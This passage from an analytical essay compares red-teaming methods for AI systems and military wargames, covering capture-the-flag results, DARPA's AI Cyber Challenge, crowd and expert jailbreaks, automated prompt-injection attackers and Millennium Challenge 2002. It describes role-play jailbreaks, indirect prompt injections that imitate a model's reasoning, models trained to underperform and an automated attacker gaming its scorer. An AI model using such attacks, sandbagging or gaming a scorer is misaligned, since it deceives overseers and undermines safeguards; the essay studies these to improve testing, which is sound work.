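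The typical active player solved 10 of the 11 tasks. The final task separated players far more sharply than the rest. Of the 124 players who solved at least ten tasks, 73 solved the final one. Only one of the other 93 did, although 46 of them tried. The best 72 players solved every task, so the event could not rank them by the number of flags. Organisers who want to compare strong teams need some flaws that almost nobody finds.

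Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that making a chatbot misjudge something is easier than extracting protected data, because the average success rates were 82.5% for misjudgement tasks and 74.6% for extraction tasks. The evidence for this conclusion is shaky. The final task, one of nine extraction tasks, required several steps, and without it the extraction average would be about 80%. That leaves a gap of two or three points, and there were only two misjudgement tasks.

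Some players also solved the final task without using the feature the organisers had expected them to exploit. The organisers accepted these solutions because they graded only the outcome. A company that ran such an event on its own product could therefore compare players, but players who captured every flag might still have missed other ways to exploit the product.

### Planted and natural flaws in the same code

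In 2025, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which the same entrants could find both planted and natural flaws. Seven teams entered automated systems that had about 143 hours to find and repair flaws in widely used C and Java programs. Most of the planted flaws were handmade imitations of old ones. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43. DARPA had first announced a mistaken total of 70 planted flaws, which would have made the share found 77%.

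In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 22 planted flaws and one natural flaw, which was in the database program SQLite (DARPA, 2024). DARPA first announced 18 natural flaws from the final, and *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25 in ten projects.

Zhang and colleagues used the list of planted flaws to study why the systems missed some of them. A few lay behind several steps of encryption, which the language models could not work through without errors. Others were in a program that reads PDF files, where one easily triggered flaw kept stalling the program and prevented the systems from reaching deeper ones. Some misses had nothing to do with skill at finding flaws, and system stability explained most of the gap in scores. One very large program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which may have crashed the systems of the teams that finished second and third.

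#### Estimating natural flaws from planted ones

If natural flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, the 25 natural flaws found would also be 86% of the total. The total would then be 25 / 0.86, or about 29, leaving only four undiscovered in 54 million lines of code, which is hard to believe. If natural flaws were half as easy to find, the total would be about 58, with 33 undiscovered. Like capture–recapture, this method underestimates the total when the undiscovered flaws are harder to find.

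Natural flaws are probably harder to find than planted ones. Zhang and colleagues tried plain fuzzing on the planted flaws, which means running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C programs. The organisers had made some of them easy on purpose, to test repairs. But the programs came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, so developers had probably already fixed many of the natural flaws that fuzzing can find. Natural failures in AI models should also be harder to find, because they remain after the developer's own tests, which newly planted failures haven't been through.

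Taylor and colleagues note that planting may also make a flaw harder to detect than one that arises by accident, because a model trained directly to underperform need not reason about it in writing. But they think their models' full abilities may be easier to recover than those of a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. Planted flaws may therefore be harder or easier to deal with than natural ones, and the direction of the difference may depend on whether the task is to detect a flaw or remove it.

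#### Do the same teams find both?

A contest with planted flaws could identify the best team even if its coverage figure were wrong. There is a little evidence for this. Team Atlanta won the final and also found the most natural flaws, according to the slides in Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. But its system kept working throughout the final while several others broke down, which gave it more time to find both types of flaw. Natural flaws could also earn points, so finding them may have helped the team win.

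OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, reports that Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects after the contest. The team 42-b3yond-6ug, which had finished sixth of seven, found 12 related to the Linux kernel and ten in other software. It ranked low mostly because of a fault in how its system submitted repairs. On points for finding flaws alone, it came second to Team Atlanta. Those points may therefore have predicted later finds better than the overall ranking did, though two teams are a small sample and 42-b3yond-6ug had expanded its system in the meantime.

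#### Knowing that something is there

A player who knows that a system contains a flag has a reason to keep looking, and can stop after finding it. Real testers don't have this information. DARPA reduced this problem by not telling teams how many flaws it had planted, according to its *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). Eight of the 48 scored challenges had no planted flaw, so teams could not assume that a challenge contained one.

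The teams did know that a finding had to be a crash they could trigger through a supplied test program. In 32 of the challenges, they also received a recent change to the code and had to find flaws that the change introduced or exposed. These challenges contained 15 of the 22 planted flaws that the systems found and plain fuzzing did not. They are a fair test of reviewing new code but weaker evidence of how well the systems search a whole program. An AI red team usually has no equivalent hint about where to look.

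### Letting participants make the mistakes

Organizers can also get flaws into a system by having people build it under pressure. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) describes three contests, held in 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams in total. Teams first had about two weeks to write a program to a given specification, such as a secure log of visitors to an art gallery. Teams then attacked each other's programs, and finally the builders repaired their own. The flaws were the builders' own mistakes rather than ones chosen to suit a contest, so nobody had a complete list of them.

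The organisers used repairs to count distinct flaws. If one repair fixed several reported failures, and a judge agreed that it corrected only one mistake, those reports counted as one flaw. In the gallery contest, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, and an automatic check rejected 15,314 of them. Builders fixed 2,252 of the remaining 9,482 with 375 repairs, or about six reports per repair. The other 7,230 reports had no repair to group them, partly because teams with no chance of a prize had little reason to finish their repairs. Even the number of distinct flaws that participants reported is therefore uncertain.

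Security flaws were even harder to count. In two of the contests, the organisers could not tell automatically whether two breaches had the same cause, so they accepted at most one breach of privacy and one breach of integrity against each program. A program with five ways to leak its data therefore counted the same as a program with one.

In the contests, larger teams found more bugs, and teams that had also built a qualifying program found significantly more security bugs than those that had not. These are correlations, since teams chose their own size and whether to build, and better programmers may have been more likely both to build a qualifying program and to find bugs. Advanced tools such as fuzzing gave no significant advantage, although plain fuzzing could find more than half of the planted flaws in DARPA's final. DARPA's flaws may have been easier for such tools to find because they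 were planted. But DARPA also counted only crashes, which fuzzing is good at finding, while Parker and colleagues gave the most points for leaked or altered data.

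## Do specialists, crowds and automated attackers find different failures?

An early exercise at Anthropic suggested that different kinds of attackers might find different failures. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers in the United States attacked twelve versions of an AI assistant. Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations. Anthropic asked them to make the assistant behave badly and let them choose how. It did not know what expertise they had, though about two-thirds of the 115 who answered a survey had a degree.

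About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated each worker's skill by using a second model to score how harmful the assistant's worst reply was, and found that some workers were clearly better than others. A worker could produce many attacks without being good at it. Some filled in a template that asked for an insulting term for group X beginning with the letter Y, which gave them a new attack for every combination of group and letter.

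The crowd also missed some kinds of attack. Ganguli and colleagues saw none that targeted the models' ability to write code, although the training data included Python. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, got harmful replies by asking the assistant to play a malevolent character, an approach that did not appear in the crowd's data.

This is a loose comparison. The staff presumably knew which model they were attacking, while the crowdworkers did not. The role-play attacks exploited the helpfulness of the models that Anthropic had trained with human feedback, and only 7,871 of the crowd's 38,961 attacks (20%) were against those models. Ganguli and colleagues don't say how long the staff spent or how many other attacks they tried.

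Expertise also affects whether people can tell that an attack has worked. Some workers asked how to build a bomb, and Anthropic did not know whether those workers could tell a working answer from nonsense. Even without technical questions, people disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Three reviewers reread and judged 1,000 of the conversations, and the agreement among them and the original attackers was 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

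### Better attackers or different ones

Anthropic's staff may have found the role-play attacks because they were better at red teaming than the crowd, or because they thought about the models differently. If skill explains the result, an organiser should hire the best people available, even if they all think alike, but if variety explains it, a slightly weaker team whose members think differently from one another could do better.

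Suppose a chatbot has 100 failures, of which 50 involve chemistry and 50 involve slang. A chemist has a 60% chance of finding each chemistry failure and a 20% chance of finding each slang failure. A linguist's chances are reversed. Each finds 40 failures on average, so by that measure they are equally skilled.

Suppose a model has 50 chemistry failures and 50 slang failures. A chemist has a 60% chance of finding each chemistry failure and a 20% chance of finding each slang failure, and a linguist has the reverse. Two such chemists, working separately, would find on average 84% of the chemistry failures (1 − 0.4²) and 36% of the slang failures (1 − 0.8²), for a total of 60. A chemist and a linguist would find 68% of each kind (1 − 0.4 × 0.8), for a total of 68, eight more than the two chemists. But two better chemists, with chances of 75% and 35%, would find about 76.

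A mixed team can therefore beat a uniform one because its members are better, or lose because they are worse, even though variety helps. To measure what variety adds, an experimenter has to compare teams whose members are equally good on their own.

### Expertise

The clearest recent evidence on skill comes from FAR.AI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) built attacks by combining techniques from a set of 67 jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources. A program chose the combinations at random for 1,000 attacks, and experts chose them for another 500. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas, covering cyberattacks and several types of weapon.

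On the weakest of the four main models, 77% of the experts' attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random attacks. On the second weakest, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The experts' attacks were also more likely to work in several areas. Neither method produced a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so this kind of expertise greatly increased the share of universal attacks where safeguards were weak but made no visible difference where they were strong.

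The experts mostly broke the models in the same places as the random attacks. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of weak model and subject area by success rate, once for experts and once for random attacks, and the two rankings were almost the same (a correlation of 0.93). They conclude that experts attack known weak points more effectively and don't uncover different ones. The design made that result likely, though, because both methods drew on the same 67 techniques and experts couldn't add their own. The experiment is good evidence that skilled people get more out of a given set of techniques, but it can't show whether they would find new ones.

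Research on ordinary software gives some idea of where the new tools might come from. For *Hackers vs. Testers*, Votipka, Stevens and colleagues (2018) interviewed 25 people who look for security flaws, either as testers who check a product before release or as outside hackers. Both groups described similar steps, such as learning how a program works and then probing where it accepts input, but they got different results, largely because their experience had taught them different things about security. Hackers had met a wider range of flaws, for example through hacking exercises and other people's bug reports. Testers had closer access to development, which helped them understand how the product was supposed to behave.

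These are people's accounts of their own work, and they don't include a count of the flaws each group found. But AI developers have the same division between staff and contractors. A member of staff may know which safeguard blocked an attack, while a contractor may have seen a dozen other companies' models fail. If Votipka and colleagues are right, giving contractors more access would not enable them to replace staff, and a hacking course would only partly prepare staff to replace contractors.

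### Background and language

In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), Google DeepMind directly tested whether people are better at attacking a model on subjects that concern them. It had 225 people in the United States hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot. A program wrote instructions for each conversation, specifying which rule the attacker should try to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be and what sort of user to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group defined by race, gender or both.

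People from the named group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders carried out the other half. The insiders got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and the outsiders in 29%. If any broken rule counts, the figures were 41% and 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Both groups came from the same pool of recruits, so they probably had similar skill, which makes this comparison fairer than most. But these rates don't show whether the insiders found different stereotypes, because two groups can have the same success rate without finding any of the same failures.

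The gap between the two groups of raters was clearer. Raters from the named group judged the chatbot to have broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for other raters. (Weidinger and colleagues give the second figure as 30% in their main text, but as 38% or 39% in their tables.) The difference was largest for hate speech (50% against 41%). For stereotypes, it was small enough that it could easily be chance (44% against 41%). Only 17% of these conversations had raters from both groups, so differences between the conversations could explain part of the gap.

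The two groups of raters also seemed to object to different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user said. An organiser who used only one group would probably miss some failures that the other could see.

#### What all the crowds missed

Weidinger and colleagues also wanted to improve coverage. They compared their conversations with those from Anthropic's 2022 data, those from the 2023 DEF CON contest, and real conversations in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and had a program sort them into 20 groups by subject.

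Most of Weidinger and colleagues' own conversations were on subjects the instructions had specified. Three groups of conversations, on gender and race bias, on racism and on medicine, made up 56% of the total. The detailed instructions gave the organisers more control over the subjects without obviously narrowing the range, but Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets rather than running an experiment. The three exercises also used different models.

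The comparison with real users is more worrying, because the crowds in all three red-teaming exercises mostly stayed away from the subjects that users complained about most. Two groups of conversations, one on advice and recommendations and one on software and images, accounted for 1,380 of the 3,165 conversations that users had flagged (44%), but only 100 of the 11,626 from the red-teaming exercises (less than 1%). Some of this gap has ordinary causes. The attackers in the DeepMind exercise could not upload files, for instance, and users may flag an answer that is merely unhelpful. But organisers had recruited the three crowds in different ways, so their shared task of making a chatbot say something bad probably mattered more here than who they were.

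#### Local knowledge

A more diverse group of attackers can find failures missing from an existing list of harms. For *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India to attack models that generate images. The 524 participants submitted 26,139 harmful images with the prompts that produced them. At one event in Nigeria, participants flagged a picture of a cat's eye, generated from a Pidgin prompt, because of a local association between cats and witchcraft. Other submissions broke religious norms or ignored local customs in ways that standard safety categories don't cover.

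Rastogi and colleagues found a much wider range of cultural references and language in these submissions than in those from Adversarial Nibbler, an earlier online contest open to anyone. They copied that contest's interface to make the comparison fair, but much else differed. The earlier contest had 3,025 submissions from 104 people. The university participants attended workshops, had supervisors and worked over 12 weeks, and the researchers repeatedly encouraged them to use their own experience and surroundings. The study therefore can't separate how much their background and the coaching each helped them find local harms.

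The cat's eye example also shows why success rates are a poor measure of the value of a participant's background. An attacker in California could have generated the same picture and moved on to the next prompt without noticing the failure. The Nigerian participants contributed by recognising it, so an organiser could perhaps get some of that benefit by showing them images that other people or programs produced.

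In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how people turn their experience of being stereotyped into attacks. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, who are stereotyped as less capable than graduates of universities in Seoul. Participants had 45 minutes each to get chatbots to repeat the stereotype. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. One participant, who had worked as a private tutor, wrote a scenario in which a parent interviews a tutor from a regional university.

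The scenario is more specific than most outsiders would have written, but there was no group of outsiders for comparison. The participants also judged their own attacks, and the DeepMind results suggest that insiders may count more replies as failures. Participants were also more distressed after the work than before, and five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended further support.

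Companies already recruit for some of this knowledge. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's red team tested one family of models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, and is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on how to test a chatbot's replies to people in distress. A native speaker can recognise a rude pun that a translation program would not catch. None of these studies measured how many failures a company would miss if it replaced such people with equally experienced English-speaking red teamers.

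### People and programs

People and programs are also hard to compare because organisers give them different instructions. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people usually begin with the goal and often list things not to do, while those for AI attackers usually begin by assigning a role and often include a statement that ethical limits do not apply. In their own experiment, rewording the instructions changed the success rate even though the attacker stayed the same, so some of the apparent difference between people and programs may come from the wording of their instructions.

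#### People who write scripts

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) studied Crucible, a website where the security company Dreadnode hosts AI capture-the-flag challenges that anyone can try. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. Users eventually solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts on it, and 47.6% of the time when they worked only by hand.

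Users chose their own method, though, and those who can write a script to attack a chatbot are probably better at attacking chatbots in general. The researchers also had to guess who was using a script. One of their rules counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated, so some of the advantage may come from persistence. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the user had also worked by hand, so this is largely a comparison of people with and without a tool.

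Scripts did best on challenges that required systematic searching, while working by hand sometimes did better on those that required an unusual idea. People who solved a challenge by hand were also often faster. These results fit the view that people and programs are good at different things, but everyone was looking for the same 30 flags, so the results are weak evidence about failures that nobody had planted.

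#### Five hundred people against a search program

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) compared human attackers with an automated program. They mainly wanted to show that twelve published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. Their online contest for human attackers had more than 500 participants, ten models and five defences. Participants wrote indirect prompt injections for AI agents doing jobs such as arranging travel or managing messages. First prize was $8,000, the next six people shared $6,600, and the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200.

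The program kept a collection of earlier attempts. In each round, a language model rewrote some of them, the program tried the new versions on the target, and another model scored how close they had come to succeeding. The program had up to 800 tries per scenario. People and the program both attacked 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded. The program succeeded in 20 of them (69%), so only people broke the other nine.

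The participants had to meet a stricter requirement than the program. Their attacks scored in the contest only if the agent carried out the attacker's task and also finished the user's task, while the program only had to achieve the attacker's task. Nasr and colleagues counted only the attacker's task for both sides in their main results, but the participants had still written their attacks to meet the stricter requirement. They had also written them to be as short as possible, because the contest deducted points for length.

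Individual participants did much worse than the crowd. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

Pooling people's attempts helps even when everyone is identical, because each attempt is another chance to succeed. The crowd's 100% therefore doesn't show that differences in how its members thought made it more successful. Among 300 people who each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 95% of the time. The program had only one run at each scenario, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that several fresh starts would have improved its score considerably. A fair test of whether variety helps would give the program as many fresh starts as there were people.

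The program tried other languages, encodings and fake system messages, and on a quick look the researchers saw no completely new strategy. Another of their automated attackers learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring by repeating the target phrase over and over, which raised its score without showing much about the defence.

#### GPT-Red

Nine months later, an automated attacker did far better than people on a similar task. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to attack other models. It practised against a varied set of models that were learning to resist its attacks, so it had to keep finding new ones. OpenAI used as much computing power to train it as for some of its largest training runs of the same type.

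OpenAI then built a copy of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena and compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on it, using GPT-5.1 as the target. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

People may have had less opportunity than GPT-Red to find successful attacks. OpenAI does not give the number of attempts for either. GPT-5.1 joined the original contest only for the last wave, so if the human figure comes from that contest, participants had little time to learn the model's weaknesses. GPT-Red had not seen these scenarios before, but it had trained by attacking language models and could break almost every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5. Even so, a company that can afford such an attacker no longer needs a crowd to get a high success rate.

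OpenAI might still need people to find the failures that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red broke 84% of the scenarios and human red teamers broke 13%, but these rates don't show whether they broke the same ones. People may have broken only scenarios that GPT-Red also broke, which would add nothing to its coverage. It is also possible that GPT-Red had failed on every scenario they broke, in which case the two together covered 97% and people found most of what GPT-Red missed. OpenAI could settle this by publishing which scenarios each side broke.

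There is now evidence that a program can find a new kind of failure. An early version of GPT-Red found what OpenAI calls a novel class of prompt injection, in which text imitates the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train later models, and the success rate fell below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. This is an excellent finding by the measures of quality used for contests, because it was new to OpenAI, was highly reproducible, and helped to produce a fix.

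However, training a model against one attacker makes that attacker's results less informative. Only about one in 2,000 of GPT-Red's direct injections now works against GPT-5.6 Sol. There may be almost no such failures left, or the remaining ones may be of a kind GPT-Red does not try. The only way to find out is to test with a different attacker, either a person or a program trained differently. OpenAI still uses human and third-party red teams alongside GPT-Red.

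People and programs can also divide the work. In the sabotage game at Anthropic, an automated agent produced the incriminating conversations, but a researcher had to read them to identify all three saboteurs. The insiders who recognised hate speech in the DeepMind study did a similar job. A company with a strong automated attacker may benefit more from varied readers than from varied attackers, though no experiment here compares the two.

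### Variety at equal skill

There is good evidence that skill matters. On the two weaker models, experts produced universal jailbreaks at 12 to 26 times the rate of random choice from the same techniques, and Anthropic's crowdworkers differed clearly in ability. Skill also matters for automated attackers. When OpenAI compared GPT-Red, which was trained to attack, with GPT-5.5, which was only instructed to, GPT-Red extracted private data in more of the ten scenarios.

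Variety of background probably also matters when deciding what counts as a failure. In the DeepMind exercise, raters from the named group reported more broken rules than other raters and seemed to object to different things, though the two groups mostly read different conversations. There is weaker evidence that attackers from varied backgrounds find different failures. In the image study, local participants found harms that the earlier contest had not, but they were also trained and supervised, and they made several times as many submissions.

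Little is known about whether variety among attackers helps when their skill is equal. The DeepMind exercise comes closest to testing this and found no significant effect on success rates. However, it could have missed a small effect, and it did not count the distinct failures that insiders and outsiders found. The 2025 contest showed that a crowd can beat its best member, but this would also be true if all the attackers were identical.

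This would not be very hard to test. An organiser could score each participant on a set of planted flaws, then form pairs with equal average scores, making some pairs from people with similar backgrounds and others from people with different ones. Every pair would attack the same model with the same instructions and number of attempts. The organiser would then count the distinct failures each pair found, using raters who did not know which pair had submitted them. People's scores would match only roughly. Automated attackers would be easier to match, because a developer could train two on different material and stop training each at the same success rate. The developer could then compare the pair's results with those from two runs of either attacker alone.

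## What does wargaming show about players, umpires and rules?

The organisers of an AI contest can find out what an attack does by running it on the model. In a wargame, attacks are only simulated, so umpires have to decide what each one would have done. Their decisions, and the rules they enforce, can determine which weaknesses the game reveals.

Suppose that in a wargame, Blue wants to land food on an island and Red wants to stop it. Each side reads a briefing, talks it over in its own room and writes down its orders. The umpires, whom Lawfare and many others call the white cell, collect both sets of orders. If Blue has sent its ships up the north channel and Red has mined it, the umpires decide how many ships get through, using a computer model, a table of odds or their own judgement. They then tell each side what it would know by that point. Blue might learn that it has lost a ship but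 not where the other mines are. Then the next turn begins.

In free play, each side can make any move the rules allow, and the umpires let the results stand. In a scripted exercise, the organisers choose some of the events, or the ending, in advance. Scripts are useful for practice, because a crew can't rehearse a landing unless the landing happens. But if the script requires Blue to land the food, the landing is not evidence that Blue had a good plan.

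### Schelling's argument for playing

In "The Role of War Games and Exercises", an essay in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a game can reveal things analysis can't because nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent can do one of those things, and the player then has to deal with it. Schelling thought games had other advantages, such as motivating people and letting them try out policies they would not want to propose seriously, but that careful analysis could in principle reach the same results without these. The blog Conversable Economist reproduces the main passage in *A Person Cannot Draw Up a List of Things* (2020).

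A participant in Cold War games told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, about an assumption that failed in this way. The first of these games was meant to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers. The participant had expected any war to escalate so fast that the important events would happen there, but after many games hardly anything had happened there.

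Schelling's argument shows that a second person helps to find moves the planner missed, but that person could be a colleague who reads the plan. A game adds an opponent who wants to win and so has a reason to keep looking. The umpires may still reject a move that the opponent finds. If the organisers never thought of it, their rules and computer models may not cover it, and they may dismiss it as unrealistic.

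### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute over umpiring comes from Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise held that summer. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the exercise as the country's largest joint military experiment, with more than 13,500 personnel. It combined live troops with 42 linked computer models and cost $250 million, according to Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015). In a scenario set in 2007, a Blue team of 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell faced a Red team of 90 under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who played a rogue commander in the Gulf.

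The command wanted to test several new concepts. One of them, operational net assessment, was supposed to combine everything known about an enemy and predict how that enemy would react. General William Kernan, who headed the command, promised free play and said that Red could win.

Van Riper had some reason to doubt this. In an exercise the year before, the umpires told him Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. The umpires had assumed that future sensors would find them. According to Zenko, the command then told Congress that the exercise supported its concepts.

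#### The strike and the umpires' count

Blue began by sending Red an ultimatum with a deadline. After two failed attempts to open talks, Van Riper decided to strike first. Red fired missiles from land, from merchant ships and from low-flying aircraft, while speedboats full of explosives attacked the fleet. Van Riper knew that Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. Zenko reports that the attack sank 19 ships, including an aircraft carrier, and that Van Riper thought it was over in five or ten minutes.

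*Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002) describes how the umpires assessed the simulated damage. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare made the first assessment. A software limitation turned out to have prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, so the officer removed every hit by those missiles, which reduced the losses by one ship. The Pentagon declassified part of the report in 2024, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low Tech Warfare* (2024).

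The umpires counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship or amphibious ship. Van Riper wrote that they had based this number on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue. In Zenko's account, Kernan told the umpires to refloat the fleet.

#### The rules that followed

Red had never been free to attack at night, because the organisers lacked the staff to run the exercise around the clock. On 29 July, they changed the night rules so that Blue's ground forces could start a fight but Red's could not. The same day, the exercise director began sending orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Red had to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. If Blue failed, the organisers planned to turn off the remaining defences. They also forbade Red to use chemical weapons or to shoot at the aircraft bringing in troops.

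In August, Blue concluded that it could not gather enough force to capture four islands, so the umpires scripted a surrender on two of them. When Blue's sensors failed to find the character Van Riper was playing, the organisers scripted the character's location each day until his planned death on 9 August. By then Van Riper had given up command and was only advising.

#### Was the restart justified?

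In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), a press briefing transcript, Kernan defended these decisions. The large transport planes were available for only 36 hours, so the live landing could not wait for imaginary chemicals to disperse. Kernan also thought the exercise had accidentally made the fleet vulnerable. Peacetime shipping rules kept the live ships in lanes near the shore, and the simulation moved the virtual ships to match them. Staff had also switched off some of the virtual ships' defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic.

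Van Riper objected mainly to presenting the exercise as support for the command's concepts, though he thought it could be presented as training. He argued that from 29 July, Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think, adapt and win.

The restart seems reasonable, because ending the exercise would have wasted the live part and the strike had already produced a useful finding. Major General Dean Cash, who ran the experiment, could see both sides and knew the attack was coming, but Blue's staff had no idea. Cash said operational net assessment had "obviously" failed. This finding doesn't depend on how many ships sank. The figure of 19 is much less reliable, because the naval officer's recount corrected one software problem but did not move the ships back out to sea.

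The scripting is harder to defend if the exercise was a test. The shortage of aircraft explains why the landing had to go ahead, but a landing against disabled defences isn't evidence that the concepts work. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the result in advance. But the command acknowledged in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that the organisers had restricted Red until "the end state was scripted" and that this ensured a Blue victory.

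Cash also thought Van Riper had confused a red team with an opposing force. A red team attacks an idea from when it is first written down, while an opposing force gives troops an opponent to fight, and its commander has to create the conditions they need. The distinction is useful, but Kernan had publicly promised that the opposing force could win. Van Riper was not a neutral witness either, since Zenko describes him as a prominent sceptic of the new concepts who set out to expose their weaknesses.

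The exercise also happened only once. Bell's headquarters had replaced another on less than two weeks' notice, and Cash had required the staff to use the new tools. A different staff, or the same staff with more freedom, might have expected the attack. Lawfare makes the general point that a single wargame shows "a" possible future, which may not be the most likely one.

### Playing the same game many times

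An organiser can reduce this problem by running a game repeatedly and changing one condition. In *Next-generation wargames*, Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018) argued for games of this kind. Their team built SIGNAL, an online game about countries with nuclear weapons, which can collect data from thousands of plays instead of a handful. The researchers can give some players an extra type of weapon and compare their decisions with those of players who don't have it.

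In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) did something similar with 580 people in 115 teams. They recruited most of the players in person at universities, military colleges and similar institutions in several countries. Each team had about four to six people and acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first scenario, a rival stirred up an uprising in a border region. In the second, the rival invaded and prepared its nuclear weapons.

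Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had an exploit, a way to hack the rival's nuclear command system and temporarily stop it from launching. Some learned that the rival could do the same to them. Both or neither was true of the other teams.

| Condition | Nuclear alert in first scenario | Nuclear use in second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
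| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, vulnerable teams without an exploit never struck first, though most earlier scholars had worried that fear would lead a vulnerable state to do so. Many players on these teams said the vulnerability had made them more cautious. The exploit seems to have been more dangerous than the vulnerability because it gave teams too much confidence.

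If the four groups were about the same size, around nine teams chose nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the chance of this would be less than one in 500. The difference between 21% and 11% is only about three teams, so it could easily be luck.

More than 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. In an ordinary wargame, the umpires would have to decide whether the nonexistent exploit worked, and their decision would change the rest of the game. Schneider and colleagues avoided this by having no umpires and no opponent. Every team faced the same second scenario whatever it had done in the first.

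This made the teams comparable, but it removed what Schelling valued most, an opponent who could surprise a team with a move it had not thought of. The experiment could therefore measure how an exploit changes decisions, but it could not have produced anything like Van Riper's attack. In *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, Schneider made a similar choice for a later series, which had two moves and fixed adjudication.

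Replacing the players with language models would be cheaper, but it can change the results. *Human vs. Machine* compared teams drawn from 107 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The simulated teams could be more aggressive than the human ones. Those models are now several generations old, so current ones may behave differently, but an organiser would still need human games to check.

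### Expert players and group discussion

Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, argue that senior officials make better players than typical survey respondents because they are more like real decision-makers. They also argue that team discussion is closer to how governments decide. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, points out that these claims still need testing. Even an experienced official may behave differently when millions of lives are really at stake.

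The experiments don't settle how much expertise matters. In the study by Schneider and colleagues, 56% of players were senior professionals, but only 15% were cyber experts and 16% nuclear experts. Experts, students and ordinary citizens all used the exploit. Schneider and colleagues left a detailed comparison of these groups for future work. *Algorithmic Stability* describes randomised games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in 2023 with players who all had at least ten years' experience in national security. Telling players different things about a rival's use of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. Since there were no novices, the games can't show whether experience explains this result.

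Whether players need to be experts depends partly on what the game is for. Players need to think like defence ministers if the game is about what a defence minister would do, but a game that looks for holes in a plan can use anyone able to find them, including students. Similarly, a failure in an AI system is real whoever finds it, although skill greatly improved the attacks in FAR.AI's experiment. But if a developer wants to know how often real criminals would find a failure, the testers need to resemble those criminals.

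Group discussion can remove unusual ideas. One player in Schneider and colleagues' study reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive" for wanting to use nuclear weapons. Another proposed disabling the rival's ability to retaliate and then launching a nuclear attack, but the group refused. The researchers know about these proposals because they surveyed each player separately as well as collecting the team's plan.

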